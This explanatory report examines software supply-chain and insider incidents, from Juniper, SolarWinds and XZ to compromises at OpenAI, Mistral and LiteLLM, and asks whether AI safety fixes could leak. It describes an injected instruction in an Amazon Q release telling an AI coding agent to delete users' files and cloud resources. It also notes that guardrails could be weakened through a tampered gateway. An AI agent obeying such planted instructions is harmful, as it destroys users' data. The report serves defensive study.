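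In 2012 a MAPP member broke the programme's confidentiality agreement. The Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma had found a flaw in the part of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely, and Microsoft released the patch on 13 March 2012. Within days, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognised data in it from his confidential report. Microsoft acknowledged that the code appeared to match information it had shared with MAPP members, and in May it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies.

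The damage seems to have been limited. The code could crash a computer but not take it over, and it became public after the patch. Microsoft reported no attack that used the leaked details before the release, although whoever had them early could have tried one.

The 2025 case looks more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. A researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Microsoft released patches for the flaws on 8 July. It later found that attackers had tried to exploit them as early as 7 July, and identified three groups it believes operate from China. Attackers also found ways around the first patches, so Microsoft had to issue emergency updates from 20 July. The Dutch security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems.

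Bloomberg reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through MAPP. The timing made this plausible. MAPP members received the first details on 24 June, 13 days before the earliest known attempts, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest and is part of Trend Micro, a security company and MAPP member. Childs thought there had been a leak somewhere.

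Timing alone doesn't show where the attackers got their method. The contest had publicly revealed in May that someone could break into SharePoint, which gave other people a reason to look for the same weakness. ProPublica then reported that engineers in China had been maintaining the affected version of SharePoint for Microsoft. That raised the possibility of another route, but ProPublica didn't show that anyone had used it. Attackers had a working method before the patch came out, but nobody has publicly shown that they got it from a MAPP member.

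Microsoft changed the programme anyway. In August 2025 it confirmed that firms in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer receive sample attack code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft declined to discuss the state of its investigation.

The new limits remove those firms' head start, so their customers will wait longer for protection. The limits don't prevent leaks from members in other countries or stop attackers from reverse-engineering the released patch.

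### Has this happened to an AI developer's safety fixes?

There appears to be no public case in which an intruder read an AI company's unreleased safety fixes and then used them. Based on the software cases, such an intruder could probably learn something useful, but we can't infer from those cases how often this happens.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Microsoft's database intrusion stayed out of the news for more than four years, and F5 reported its own partly because US securities rules require listed companies to disclose serious incidents. A leak of AI safety fixes would also be harder to trace. Software flaws usually receive a public catalogue number, which lets investigators compare an attack with a stolen list, as Microsoft tried to do. Gaps in safety classifiers normally have no such number, so if someone used a gap described in a stolen ticket to get a forbidden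 answer, the company might mistake it for an ordinary jailbreak.

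## How has altered code stayed inside trusted updates?

The intruders at F5, Mozilla and Microsoft read private files. In three other cases, attackers changed the software itself, and customers installed the altered version as an ordinary update. No public account shows that any of these changes sent a supplier's later fixes to the attacker. But the altered releases went out for anywhere from weeks to more than three years, and in two cases the attackers also gained access to the supplier's own files or bug reports.

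Altered code has entered trusted updates at different points. If someone alters the source code, every later release built from it carries the change until someone removes it. An attacker who instead alters the product during the build has to repeat the tampering for each new build. Attackers can also alter the release files, the archives that users download, so that they contain something the public source does not.

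| Case | Source code | What customers received | Altered releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper ScreenOS | Altered | Altered | August 2012 to December 2015 |
| SolarWinds Orion | Clean | Altered | March to June 2020 |
| XZ Utils | Hidden code, harmless by itself | The hidden code and a script that activated it | February and March 2024 |

Comparing the source with the finished product could in principle have exposed the SolarWinds and XZ changes, but not the Juniper change, because there the two matched.

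### Juniper and the changed constant

Juniper Networks' NetScreen devices are firewalls that also run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let employees reach the office network from home. On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. It gave few details, so outside researchers compared the altered and repaired versions. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues traced a VPN weakness to one changed constant in the random number generator.

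An encrypted connection stays secret only if its keys do, and the device makes those keys from random numbers. To produce them, it keeps a small secret number, called the state, and repeatedly runs a formula on it that gives a random number and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same formula and predict every number that follows.

ScreenOS used a formula called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. It has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from the result to the number. If s is the current state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, the generator computes:

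output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

An eavesdropper who sees the output can recover the point sQ but not s. That is normally enough to keep the state secret. Suppose, however, that the eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying sQ by d then gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. (The generator leaves out two of the 32 bytes of each coordinate, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.)

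Anyone who can choose Q can arrange to know d by picking a secret number and multiplying P by it to get Q. For everyone else, finding d means solving the hard problem that keeps elliptic curve cryptography secure. So the person who replaced Juniper's Q could have been the only one able to decrypt the VPN traffic of every customer who installed the new version.

The device also sent out the output that an eavesdropper needed, in the random number it transmits at the start of each connection. In ScreenOS this number was 32 bytes long. Most devices in an internet-wide survey sent 20 bytes, too few for the attack to be practical. The researchers tested the whole attack on a Juniper device they had bought, after installing their own Q. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later version of their analysis, reports that they decrypted connections in all three set-ups they tried, each time using only that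 connection's recorded traffic. Some set-ups would have resisted the attack, such as older-style connections that also used a strong shared password.

### Why Juniper's checks passed

The intruder changed very little besides Q. ScreenOS tested its generator by feeding it a fixed input and comparing the result with a stored answer, and the intruder replaced that answer too. The new output looked as random as the old, so no statistical test could tell them apart. A reviewer who noticed the edit would have seen one long number in place of another, and could not have told from the number whether anyone knew d. Juniper then built and distributed the releases itself, so a customer who checked their origin would have found that they came from Juniper.

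Such a small edit was enough because of Juniper's own earlier mistakes. When Juniper introduced Dual EC in 2008, it meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw output an attacker needs. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS against a US government standard didn't notice. Checkoway and colleagues consider the 2008 changes more consequential than the later tampering, and as far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made them. In a product without this weakness, an intruder would have had to make much larger changes, which a reviewer is more likely to spot.

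Even a public controversy about Dual EC didn't expose the change. In September 2013 the New York Times strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator. The next month, Juniper published an article reassuring customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own constant and passed the output through the second generator. Neither claim was true of the current software, and Juniper had been shipping the intruder's constant for over a year. Presumably nobody checked the released code against the original value before publishing the article.

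### What Juniper's later updates did

Later updates preserved the change. The affected versions run from 6.2.0r15 to r18 and from 6.3.0r12 to r20, 13 version numbers in all. By April 2013 the code also contained a second backdoor, a fixed password that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator, so customers who installed every update got both backdoors.

Juniper's first repair, released in December 2015, was also incomplete because it restored the old Q but kept Dual EC and the programming error. The company has never explained how it generated that Q, so outsiders cannot rule out that somebody knows the matching d. Juniper promised to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

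The attacker could read customers' VPN traffic if they knew d and could intercept the connections. Juniper said in its advisory that there is no way to detect whether anyone did. There are no publicly confirmed victims, but because the eavesdropping is passive, there might be none even if the attacker did it for years.

It is unclear whether the attacker could also read Juniper's fixes. Someone who can change a source repository can normally read it, so an attacker with access for all three years would have seen each fix before customers got it. But the constant stayed in the product without further effort, so the attacker might have needed access for only a day. An altered release that survives for three years is therefore weak evidence that the attacker had access for that long. The second backdoor would suggest that the attacker stayed longer or returned, if the same people inserted it.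 Checkoway and colleagues describe the two changes as apparently unrelated, and Juniper has refused to give more details.

### SolarWinds and the altered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of programs that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In December 2020, after the security firm FireEye discovered that it had been hacked, SolarWinds acknowledged that someone had put malicious code into Orion's updates. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* records that on 15 April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, for the attack.

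SolarWinds first dated the intrusion to September 2019, and TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* gives the day as 4 September. In May 2021, the company revised this to an earlier date. According to TechTarget, SolarWinds had found that the attackers had access to its development environment nine months before their test run, which puts their arrival at around January 2019.

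| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About January 2019 | Attackers have access to the development environment |
| October 2019 | An Orion release contains changes that appear to test whether the attackers can insert code |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers start inserting the working backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the affected versions |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
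| 13 December 2020 | SolarWinds discloses the tampering |

*SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, explains how the insertion worked. A hidden program on a build server waited until the server began compiling Orion's source code into a program that computers can run, then swapped one source file for an altered copy. It put the original back when the compiler finished, so anyone who looked at the file before or after the build would have seen the normal version.

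SecurityWeek reports SolarWinds' finding that the attackers had not modified any source code repository, so code review could not have caught the change. The attackers also wrote their additions to avoid producing warnings in the build logs. Code signing could not help either, because a company that signs its software after the build signs whatever the build produced. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, SolarWinds later replaced its signing certificate and added checks on the finished product. Building the same source on a separate system and comparing the results might have exposed the altered code.

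While the hidden program was running, new versions of Orion also contained the backdoor. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* lists the affected versions, which include a hotfix (a small release meant to correct problems quickly) and test versions of the next major release. Customers who promptly installed the hotfix received the attackers' code along with SolarWinds' corrections.

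Before the program swapped the source file, it checked that the file exactly matched the version the attackers expected. If a SolarWinds engineer had since edited the file, the program would have left it alone, because the swap could have broken the build and sent developers looking for the cause. To keep inserting the backdoor after such an edit, the attackers would have had to obtain the new file and adapt their copy. Juniper's constant did not need this kind of updating, but tampering during the build gives an attacker a reason to keep reading the supplier's source code.

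### From 18,000 installations to fewer than 100 victims

Many more SolarWinds customers received the backdoor than were hacked through it. In a regulatory filing that Krebs on Security (2020) summarises, SolarWinds said that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. In May 2021 the company estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor.

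Both figures come from SolarWinds, which had an interest in keeping them low, although it said the second was consistent with estimates from the US government and other researchers. The gap makes sense for spies, who could choose the most useful networks and leave the rest alone. Counting all 18,000 as victims therefore overstates the espionage, but thousands of organisations beyond the 100 still had to find out whether they had been spied on.

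The attackers withdrew in June 2020, so new builds no longer carried the backdoor. Updating to a later version would have replaced the altered code, but an attacker who had already used it to move elsewhere in a customer's network could remain there. CISA expected removing the attackers from compromised networks to be highly complex.

The attackers' access to SolarWinds' own records is the part of this case that most resembles a leak of fixes. They got into some employees' email accounts, created and moved files that the company believes contained source code, and gathered files on an intermediate server, probably to copy them out. They had access from about January 2019 to at least June 2020, so they could have read the company's fixes as engineers wrote them. There is no public evidence that they looked for unreleased fixes or used one. They may have had little need to, since their backdoor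 already gave them access to the customers they wanted.

### XZ Utils and the helpful maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs that many Linux systems rely on. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how a contributor using the name Jia Tan went from submitting a harmless first patch in October 2021 to controlling the project's releases.

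Jia Tan's early patches were useful, or at least look fine in retrospect. Between April and June 2022, people using other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Their email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fake identities meant to pressure him. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and issued their first release in March 2023. The first release with the backdoor, version 5.6.0, followed on 24 February 2024, about two years and four months after Jia Tan's first patch.

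Jia Tan was an insider, because Collin had given them access. Freund (2024), the Microsoft engineer who found the backdoor, considered whether someone had instead broken into an honest maintainer's computer in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He thought this less likely, because the maintainer had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the problems the backdoor caused.

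Jia Tan put most of the backdoor in the public repository, inside compressed test files, which the project uses to check how its software handles valid and damaged data. Reviewers cannot read these files like source code, and the project's notes already described many of them as handmade. The rest of the backdoor was a script, included only in the release files, that extracted the hidden code and added it to the program during the build. Collin confirms in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), a statement on the project's website, that the test files are harmless without the script.

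The extra script was easy to overlook because release files for this kind of software routinely contain items that are not in the repository. Developers generate these items when they package a release, to save users some work. Signatures did not protect users either, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases and signed both altered ones. A user who checked a signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from an official maintainer.

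Once a Linux distribution included the altered version, the holder of a secret key could run commands on an affected machine without logging in. The backdoor made this possible by interfering with the program that administrators use to connect to machines remotely. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) quotes a report that nobody had seen the backdoor used. Freund noticed that remote logins had become unusually slow and raised the alarm in late March, weeks before the altered version would have entered the main releases of Debian and Red Hat Linux. Until then, it had mostly reached test versions.

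### A backdoor with its own updates

Ordinary bug reports helped the attacker make the XZ backdoor harder to notice. Version 5.6.0 caused errors in a tool that developers use to find memory problems, and engineers working on Red Hat's distributions began to see them in early March. As the project's maintainer, Jia Tan could answer these complaints. On 8 March, Jia Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction, and the next day replaced the test files with versions that stopped the errors. Version 5.6.1 came out that day with the improved backdoor.

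Replacing old test files attracts attention, so Jia Tan also prepared a less noticeable way to update the backdoor. According to *The xz attack shell script* (2024), version 5.6.1 could look for further instructions in new test files. Jia Tan could then have updated the backdoor by adding what looked like another routine test. Freund warned about the backdoor before any release had used this mechanism.

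On 29 February a developer publicly proposed that systemd, a program that starts and manages other services on Linux, should stop loading the XZ library automatically. This also threatened the attack, because the backdoor depended on systemd loading the library. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and over the following weeks Jia Tan and at least one probable accomplice urged distributions to adopt version 5.6.1. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the proposal made the attackers hurry. If so, they were reacting to advance notice of a fix, which they could get without special access because the systemd developers work in public.

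Jia Tan also weakened a defence in the public source code. On 28 February, they added a small typing error that disabled the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. As a result, the build software would always have treated Landlock as unavailable. The change lists Collin as its committer, and he may simply have missed the error. The error's purpose is unclear, since it had no part in the remote-login backdoor.

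When the news broke, Debian went back to version 5.4.5. That removed the backdoor, but Jia Tan was already issuing releases when that version came out, so somebody still had to check their other contributions. Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024, with notes from his review.

Of the three cases, XZ most clearly resembles a channel that gives an attacker early news of weaknesses. In November 2022 Collin changed the address for bug reports to one that reached both him and the attacker, Jia Tan. Jia Tan received flaws reported privately to that address for 16 months, until the forwarding ended on 30 March 2024, the day after the public warning. In March 2023 Jia Tan also arranged to receive reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software for bugs.

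A real maintainer needs those reports, so the arrangement would not have looked suspicious. There is no public evidence that Jia Tan exploited a reported flaw before it was fixed, and the reports concerned only one small project. Jia Tan also stood to gain influence elsewhere, and may have been seeking it. On 20 March 2024, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which would have made it easier for Jia Tan to submit changes there.

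### When the customer is also a software supplier

A backdoor in one company's product can give an attacker access to another company's fixes. If a software developer had used a NetScreen device to connect remote engineers to its bug tracker, someone who knew the secret number d and could intercept the traffic might have read any tickets that weren't separately encrypted. An Orion customer that wrote software would have faced a similar danger if the attackers had moved from its monitoring system to its source code. This would be a supply-chain compromise of the customer, even if the customer's own build pipeline was clean.

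The public accounts of the three cases do not describe anyone collecting unreleased fixes this way. An attacker who did so would leave less evidence than one who altered code. Freund could examine the altered XZ library because it was on his computer, and the Juniper researchers could compare old and new versions of ScreenOS years later. Reading a bug tracker does not alter the product, so the only record may be an entry in the second company's access logs.

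## How far have outside attackers reached into AI developers?

Outside attackers have got into internal code repositories at OpenAI and a code management system at the French developer Mistral AI. They have also put malicious code into official releases of software that people use with AI models. Nobody has confirmed that the attackers reached model weights or altered a safety system in any of the seven incidents below. But most of that reassurance comes from the companies themselves, and at least one attacker could have read fixes before their release.

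Four of the seven incidents began in another organisation's software. Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code on the computers of everyone who installs that version.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a package that many JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. Ten days later, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated job that helps sign its Mac apps had downloaded and run one of these versions. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex programming tools and the Atlas browser, so anyone who copied the certificate could have signed their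 own program as OpenAI's.

OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of when the job ran the malicious code and when it loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. It found no altered software, no misuse of the certificate and no sign that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property.

The company traced the problem to two settings. The job identified one of its components by a movable label instead of an exact version, so it would accept whatever the label pointed to that day. It also had no minimum release age, a rule for ignoring new package versions until they have been public for a set time.

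The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers had taken over the npm account of the maintainer of Axios. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. If Google is right, North Korean hackers ran code inside the process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps. They may not have been targeting OpenAI, since anyone who installed the compromised versions of Axios received the same backdoor.

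### TanStack and the two unprotected devices

Six weeks later, another malicious package infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used those employees' access to enter a limited number of internal source code repositories. OpenAI confirmed that they took "limited credential material" from the repositories and said the attack affected no other information or code. It found no altered software, no compromise of its production systems and no misuse of the stolen credentials.

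The same repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI said it was replacing the certificates as a precaution, but did not say whether they had been stolen. For the Mac apps, this was the second replacement in two months. A thief with a certificate would still have needed a way to get a fake app onto people's computers. On a Mac, the thief would also have needed notarization, an automated approval from Apple. OpenAI had arranged to block notarization for anything new signed with the old certificate.

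The malicious package came from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to the hacking group TeamPCP, which released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on 11 May. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the group released them all within six minutes.

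TanStack said that the attackers had tampered with a cache, a store of files that the project's build pipeline reuses to save time, without tricking a maintainer or stealing a password. When the pipeline next created a token for publishing packages, the planted files stole it. GitLab notes in its security advisory that the malware therefore went out under a trusted identity, which is why valid provenance records did not stop it.

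The malware was also a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole developers' credentials, which attackers could use to publish malicious versions of the packages those developers maintained. The same campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day.

### Why the gap between the two attacks matters

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started to phase in a minimum release age, checks on the origin of new packages and tighter protection for the credentials in its build pipeline. The two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

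OpenAI had found the weakness and chosen a fix, but was still installing it when a different group of attackers came in by a similar route. The exposure window applies to a developer's own staff as much as to its customers. The two attacks were 41 days apart, and for the last 31 days anyone could read on OpenAI's website that its signing job had lacked a minimum release age. That disclosure probably made no difference to a worm that infected whatever it could. But an intruder who could read the schedule for the new settings would have known which employees were still unprotected, and could have picked targets among them.

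Companies have good reason to introduce new settings in phases, since a mistake could stop everyone from working at once. It would still make sense to start with people who can open repositories containing signing certificates. Otherwise an attacker needs to find only one of them who doesn't have the new settings yet.

A minimum release age has drawbacks too. A one-day wait would have kept out all the malicious Mistral and LiteLLM packages described below, because each stayed on the public registries for less than four hours. But it would delay every genuine security patch by a day, unless the company made exceptions, and it only works if somebody else finds the malicious code during the wait.

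### Mistral's packages and the files for sale

The TanStack worm also reached Mistral. Mistral (2026) says that an infected developer device was involved, and that the attack led to malicious versions of the packages that customers' programs use to call its models. The npm versions were harmless because they tried to run a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version collected credentials from any Linux computer that loaded it. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) records that the first malicious npm versions appeared at 22:45 UTC on 11 May. Every malicious version was gone by 04:00 the next morning.

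Mistral reported no impact on its infrastructure and closed its investigation on 14 May. But TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* quotes the company confirming to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

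The two statements can both be true, because a developer's stolen credentials may give access to a code management system but not to the servers that run the models. Still, a customer who read only the advisory would not have known that the attackers had reached any of Mistral's internal code.

TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more, and offered about 5 GB of what it called internal repositories for $25,000. It threatened to publish everything for free if no buyer appeared within a week, as quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The group claimed the files covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and model delivery. No public evidence confirmed the files were authentic when the offer appeared, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

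Mistral's confirmation makes it likely that the group had something, but it doesn't support the group's description of the contents, which a seller has reason to exaggerate. The low price might mean that the files had little value, or only that the thieves wanted money quickly. If the claim about benchmarking were true, a buyer might have found held-out tests among the files, and Mistral would need to replace them.

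### LiteLLM and the security scanner

LiteLLM is a gateway library that lets a company send all its requests to models from several AI developers without writing separate code for each. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. The gateway needs its customers' keys for the AI services, which makes it attractive to thieves.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The company's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes and that the company believes the attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in its build pipeline. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that five days before the upload, attackers had redirected the version labels of a Trivy component to a malicious release.

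*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three decisions that allowed a compromised scanner, Trivy, to lead to a compromised release. LiteLLM ran every step of its pipeline in one shared environment, kept long-lived passwords for publishing releases there, and had not set Trivy to a specific version. The scanner could therefore read the publishing passwords, although it did not need them. The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without having to change LiteLLM's source code.

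The malware was discovered by accident because a bug made it keep copying itself until the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at the firm Futuresearch, ran out of memory. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that he was using the code editor Cursor at the time. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have remained available for much longer than 40 minutes.

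Even that was long enough to do a lot of damage. In August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain in the archive suggests that some of its data leaked, but does not show that anyone broke into its network.

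Researchers attribute the March attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack. The security firm Hunt.io found the same block of internet addresses in the Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack attacks, which is fairly good evidence of a connection. Later attacks will be harder to attribute, because TeamPCP has since given its worm away and offered a $1,000 prize for attacks that use it.

### LiteLLM and the key that nobody revoked

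LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes, including signed releases, a private publishing repository and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October, the new pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

The company traced this to a mistake in May. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence from LiteLLM's own analysis:

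| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | An employee accidentally publishes a file containing the master key to a system that runs AI agents; the team removes the file but does not revoke the key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key, takes the access token of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, and then steals two engineers' tokens |
| The week of 21 October | LiteLLM temporarily lets any two engineers start and approve a release |
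| 21 October, 11:39 UTC | The attacker publishes the malicious version |
| 21 October, 12:06 UTC | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports it |
| 21 October, 13:23 UTC | PyPI blocks it |

LiteLLM had given the owner's token to its AI agents so that they could propose changes to the code. The agents did not need an owner's powers for this, but nobody had restricted the token, so the outside attacker gained insider access to every repository the company kept on GitHub.

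For the next 11 days, the attacker could have read LiteLLM's unreleased fixes as engineers wrote them. This is the clearest example of continuing access among the seven incidents. There is no public evidence that the attacker looked for fixes, and everything LiteLLM has described suggests the attacker wanted to publish malware. An intruder who published nothing could have kept reading, and LiteLLM might have taken much longer to notice.

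LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to deliver bug fixes to customers more often. The attacker already held two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The attacker may have been watching for such a change or may have been lucky. With an owner's token, they might eventually have found another way around the old rule, but the office laptop would have been a harder obstacle.

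The attacker also pointed the release pipeline at a copy of the project whose name had one extra hyphen. LiteLLM's official source code stayed clean, as SolarWinds' had. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) had been safe, but this time customers who fetched the latest image also got the malware. Those images remained available until 14:20 UTC.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security firm Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the October version. Many of those were probably by automated systems, so the number of affected organisations must be smaller. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. Such theft lets a criminal run a model at a victim's expense, but it gives no access to the weights or to the developer's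 fixes.

The malware in the LiteLLM gateway stole credentials. Some customers also run their safety filters, or guardrails, inside LiteLLM. An attacker who controls a release could in principle weaken those filters for every customer who installs it, without access to the company that made the model. Nobody has reported that either attacker did this.

### An instruction to delete files in Amazon's release

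In July 2025 an attacker changed the instructions given to an AI programming assistant, the version of Amazon Q Developer that runs inside Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. Amazon Web Services acknowledged in a security bulletin that someone had used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the assistant's public repository. Amazon then included the code in an official release, version 1.84.0.

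The addition contained an instruction in ordinary English for the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had prevented the instruction from running and that it had harmed no customer's systems. The company withdrew the release and replaced it with a clean version.

The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they had deliberately made the code defective as a warning about Amazon's security. Nobody can independently verify that claim. Either way, an outsider's change had reached users as an official update, and they were protected because the code didn't work. A scanner for known malware might also miss such an instruction, since it is only a few sentences of text.

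### OpenAI's internal messages

In the oldest of the seven incidents, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The incident involved no altered software. OpenAI had not announced it, and the newspaper's account came from two unnamed people. They said the hacker had taken details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not got into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

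OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

This is the only one of the seven incidents in which the main reported loss was knowledge about how to build AI. It is also the one with the least public detail. No public account describes the hacker reading about an unrepaired flaw or a planned safeguard, though employees who discuss new technology may well discuss its weaknesses too. The public learned of the intrusion only because somebody told a reporter, more than a year after the staff found out.

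### What each attacker reached

A company investigating itself has the best access to the evidence but a strong interest in reassuring its customers. Its first account may also be honestly mistaken. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found the engineers' tokens in its logs, where Claude Code had accidentally left them. Two days later it published the explanation about the unrevoked key and warned that parts of its earlier updates were inaccurate. OpenAI published its findings on TanStack two days after the malicious packages appeared, and Mistral closed its investigation after three, so neither had much time to find an intruder who was trying to stay hidden.

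| Incident | What attackers read or copied | What they changed | Weights or safety systems | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI technology | Nothing reported | Hacker did not reach the systems that hold the models | Unnamed people, through The New York Times |
| Amazon Q Developer, July 2025 | Nothing reported | An official release, which told an AI agent to delete files | Changed the agent's instructions; no report about weights | Amazon; the claim of a deliberate defect is the hacker's |
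| OpenAI and Axios, March 2026 | Probably not the signing certificate | No altered OpenAI software found | No compromise of systems or intellectual property found | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026 | Limited credentials, from repositories that also held signing certificates | No altered OpenAI software found | No compromise of production systems or intellectual property found | OpenAI |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Data outside the core code repositories; **attackers' claim:** 5 GB of code for training, benchmarking and model delivery | Packages that customers use to call its models | Company denies any compromise of research and testing environments | Mistral, and its statement in TechRadar; TeamPCP for the claim |
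| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing passwords, then customers' credentials | Two releases on PyPI | No report of altered guardrails | LiteLLM; Hudson Rock on the customers |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Access to all repositories for 11 days, engineers' tokens, then customers' credentials | The release pipeline and one release | No report of altered guardrails | LiteLLM; Wiz on the customers |

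## What have insiders at AI companies done, and can an AI agent be one?

An engineer at an AI developer can usually read the company's code as part of the job, without the stolen key that LiteLLM's attacker needed. In the best-known cases of insiders misusing such access, an engineer copied Google's trade secrets, ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging its training runs, and staff at xAI reportedly changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. Nobody has reported that any of them leaked unreleased safety fixes, but the cases show how much ordinary staff can access and how long misuse can go unnoticed.

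### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer for training models. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could copy and modify Google's technology.

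The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of March 2024 describes a Google system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. The system raised no alarm about Ding's uploads. According to the department, quoted in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, this was because he had first converted the material into a different format.

The system did catch another upload, which Ding made in early December 2023 while he was in China. The indictment says he told Google's investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information in his possession. Google searched his earlier network activity only at the end of that month, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then found the older uploads, about 19 months after the first one,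 compared with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage intrusions.

Google had therefore held the evidence for over a year before anyone looked at it. Its building records were less useful. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge several times while Ding was in China to make it seem he was at the office.

Ding collected files for nearly a year, then apparently stopped in the spring of 2023, although he still had his job and his access. When he downloaded those files to his own computer in December, less than two weeks before he resigned, even the newest were about seven months old. He could still have read newer documents at his desk and remembered what mattered, leaving no upload for Google to find. Memorizing would work poorly for stealing chip designs but well for stealing a one-page description of a gap in a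 safety filter.

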